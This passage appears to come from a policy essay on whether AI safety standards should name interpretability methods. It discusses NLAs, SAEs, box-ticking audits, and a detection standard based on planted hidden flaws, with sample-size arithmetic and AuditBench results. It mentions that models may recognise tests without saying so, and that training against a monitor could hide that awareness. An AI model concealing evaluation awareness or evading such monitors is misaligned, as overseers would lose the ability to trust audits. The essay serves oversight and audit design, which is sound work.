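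The method concerns people's understanding of a safety argument, so a developer could follow it without using interpretability. The tests would be useful if the argument relied on an NLA. For example, "The model did not suspect a test" simplifies something like "a grader found no mention of a test in 50 sampled explanations". A decision-maker who understands the difference should be able to predict that the sample could miss a short suspicious passage, and say what evidence would change the decision.

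Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on a published argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They found that the method was workable and led them to improve the safety argument and the system design. They also wrote tests for the decision-maker, but nobody took them, so we don't yet know whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from a well-rehearsed answer.

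### Whether a standard should name interpretability

The main argument for naming interpretability in a standard is that it would create demand. A safety team that wants to train an NLA before a release has to compete for staff and computing power with teams whose work is compulsory. A requirement would help the safety team get those resources and give outside auditors grounds to ask for activations. Suppliers would also know there was a market before they spent years building tools.

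A standard could also make results easier to compare. Anthropic changed its steering settings from one model to the next, so it is hard to tell from its cards whether the effect of evaluation awareness has declined. A standard could require developers to repeat at least one test unchanged, report results for random vectors alongside it and say how many directions they tried. Comparing results between companies would still be difficult because each NLA is trained for a particular model, so a rate of 20% from one may not mean the same as 20% from another.

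The case against requiring a specific method is that methods change faster than standards do. Suppose a regulator had required SAEs in 2024, when they were the most prominent method. By mid-2026, Google DeepMind had given them lower priority and Anthropic had published NLAs, but developers would still have had to train a large SAE for every new model, perhaps with staff and computing power they could have used for something better.

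Naming a method in a rule also encourages box-ticking. A developer could run an SAE on a few dozen harmless prompts, report that no feature for deception was active, and technically comply. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing in general could become a "checkbox exercise". The risk is greater for interpretability because few readers of an audit can tell a serious white-box analysis from a superficial one.

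A numerical limit on a white-box result could do more harm than a superficial test. If a regulator set a maximum rate of unspoken evaluation awareness, as measured by an NLA, developers might find it easiest to comply by training the model until the NLA stopped detecting this awareness, even if the model still recognised tests.

A duty to disclose would avoid most of these problems. Developers would state which white-box methods, if any, they used on each model, which snapshots they examined and what they found. This would take little effort and leave developers free to choose their methods. Outsiders could also see how fast the methods spread, though disclosure wouldn't ensure that developers used them well.

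### A detection standard that leaves the method open

A regulator could instead set a performance standard that requires auditors to find a given share of hidden flaws in test models, with few false alarms, using any method they choose. Auditors would then have reason to use interpretability only if it compared well with other methods, such as prompting and searching the training data.

The regulator would first have to decide how accurate an audit must be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and the auditor wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If the auditor finds 80% of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to about 2.3%. To lower it to about 1%, the auditor would have to find 91% of flaws. At the 80% detection rate, about 36% of flags would be false, so flagged models would need a second investigation before anyone acted on the result.

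Proving such performance takes many test models. If an auditor's true detection rate is $s$, the chance of finding all of $n$ independent flaws is $s^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 80%, an auditor with a perfect score needs enough flawed models that

$$0.8^n \le 0.05$$

The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Test models needed if the auditor makes no mistakes |
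|---|---|
| Finds at least 80% of flaws | 14 flawed |
| Finds at least 91% of flaws | 32 flawed |
| Wrongly flags at most 5% of harmless models | 59 harmless |

A small test would also fail many good auditors. With 30 flawed models, an auditor could miss at most two and still demonstrate a detection rate of 80%. An auditor with a true detection rate of 90% would pass only about 41% of the time. A regulator could use more models or accept less certainty, but should decide which before seeing any results.

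An average can hide failure on the most dangerous kind of flaw, so the rule would need a minimum for each kind. In AuditBench, for example, the best tool did much worse on models that had learned their behaviour from conversations. AuditBench has 14 behaviours in each of four versions, which is just enough flawed models to demonstrate a detection rate of 80% for each version if the auditor misses none. It has no harmless models, and its flaws are public, so a regulator could use the same design but would need new test models.

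Someone other than the developer and the auditor should make the flawed test models and keep the flaws secret. Where possible, the test models should be copies of the model under audit, because a tool that works on Llama may fail on Claude. The auditor should have the same time, access and tools as in the real audit. Repeated runs on one flawed model help measure consistency but don't count as tests of additional flaws. The regulator would have to repeat the test when a new generation of models or a substantially different auditing agent appeared.

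Good results on planted flaws might not carry over to natural ones. Developers could help check this by keeping model snapshots whose problems they later understood, such as the early version of Opus 4.6 that switched languages. An auditor who didn't know the history would examine these alongside unaffected snapshots. There would be too few snapshots to estimate a precise error rate, but if the auditor repeatedly missed the problems, that would be a strong reason to distrust a high score on planted flaws.

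A pass mark of 80% would be premature, since none of the toolsets in AuditBench reached it overall. A regulator could begin by requiring auditors to take the test and publish their scores, then set a minimum once it knew what good auditors could achieve. OpenAI has already accepted a similar principle by limiting how far chain-of-thought monitorability may decline in its own models, though it hasn't specified the number.

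Under a rule like this, developers might meet the minimum for easier flaws with black-box methods alone, and would then have no regulatory reason to add white-box ones. Demand for interpretability would come from the hardest cases. Almost nothing helped with AuditBench's hardest group of models, so a strict minimum there would require better methods than any AuditBench tested.
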